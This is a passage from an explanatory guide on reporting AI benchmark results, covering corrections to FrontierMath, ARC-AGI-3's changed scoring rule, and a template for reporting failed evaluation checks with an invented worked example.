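Preregistration doesn't require a team to keep grading by an answer key it discovers is wrong. The team can publish both the original and corrected scores, explain the difference, and apply the correction to every model it compares. Gozel did something similar by reporting her results with and without two tests that had no basis in the task description, and Ren and colleagues kept an uninterpretable checkpoint's estimates in their table but marked them.

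The team still has to choose a headline score, since most readers will remember only one. If anyone can verify the error, as with code that reads INCORRECT as CORRECT, the corrected score should be the headline and the old score should go in a change log. If the correction depends on judgment, such as whether a task description was too vague, the score under the original rule is the safer headline, because the team chose that rule before knowing which models it would help.

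#### FrontierMath's corrected problems

In 2026, Epoch AI corrected a large part of FrontierMath. On 11 May, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but said it would publish new scores only after people had reviewed the problems. The notice gave readers a month's warning that the existing scores were unreliable.

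Epoch AI released the second version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. The first version is still online, and the new page links to it.

Corrections like these will mostly raise scores. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked as failing, and a model that makes a mistake seldom arrives at the same wrong answer by chance. If a third of the problems had wrong reference answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. A rise after the repair would therefore be a sign of one-sided checking only if Epoch AI had reviewed just the problems that a favoured model had failed, but the notice describes a review of the whole benchmark. Outsiders can't check most of the corrections, since all but 12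 of the problems are private. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of them.

The repair also makes progress harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability, but some of the difference between scores on the two versions may come from the corrected problems. To separate the effect of the corrections from real progress, one can compare the same model on both versions, then compare different models on the second version only. Scores on the 203 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged would also be useful, because the repair does not affect them.

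#### ARC-AGI-3's new scoring rule

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. The benchmark scores each level of a game by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the player took, then squaring the result. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median person and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

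Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 20 actions, the median person took 30 and a model took 60. Changing the baseline from the second-best person to the median would raise the model's score for that level from (20/60)², or 11%, to (30/60)², or 25%, without any change in how the model played.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the human baseline. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach however well someone played afterwards. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% overall. Both reasons are sensible, but the change did more than correct an error, because a score of 100% now requires matching a typical person rather than the second-best.

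ARC Prize describes the effect as a marginal increase of 0.5 points for both people and AI. However, its revised paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists scores of 0.10% to 0.50% for the leading models at release. Half a point is not marginal compared with those scores, and a model that now scores 0.10% can't have gained that much, so the 0.5 points must be an average over other results. A table of each model's score under both rules would have been more informative.

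The games and the scoring rules both changed on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, which lists the identifiers of the old and new game versions. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) counts fifteen replaced games and warns that comparisons across that date mix the effects of agent quality, benchmark content and scoring method.

A team that kept the number of actions for each level can recalculate an old score under the new scoring rule, but it has to rerun the games whose content changed. Publishing the old score, the recalculated score and the score from a new run would show how much of the difference came from the scoring rule.

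A written description of the new rule may not be enough to recalculate a score. The formula in the revised paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows up to 132% for a level, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. Publishing the scoring code with the description avoids such doubt.

### A reporting template

For each failed check, a report can give the following details, here filled in for the invented team whose disk ran out of space.

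| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check | Share of runs without a usable score |
| Threshold | At most 2%, fixed before the first run |
| Result | Failed: 60 of 1,000 runs (6.0%) |
| Runs affected | 60 runs whose data files did not load because the disk was full; run numbers in the published log. The other 940 loaded their files in full |
| Action taken | Freed disk space and reran the 60 tasks once each, with the same model version and settings: 21 passed, 39 failed |
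| Who decided | A reviewer who saw the error logs but not the scores |
| Score if invalid runs count as fails | 56.0% |
| Score if invalid runs are dropped | 59.6% |
| Bounds without a rerun | 56.0% to 62.0% |
| Score after the rerun (headline) | 58.1%, with a 95% margin of ±3.1 points |

If the evaluation compares several models, each needs its own column, so that readers can see whether the fault affected one model more than another. The report should also include the checks that passed, though these need only the first three rows. A single failure among forty checks may well be a false alarm, and readers can't judge that unless they know how many checks the team ran.
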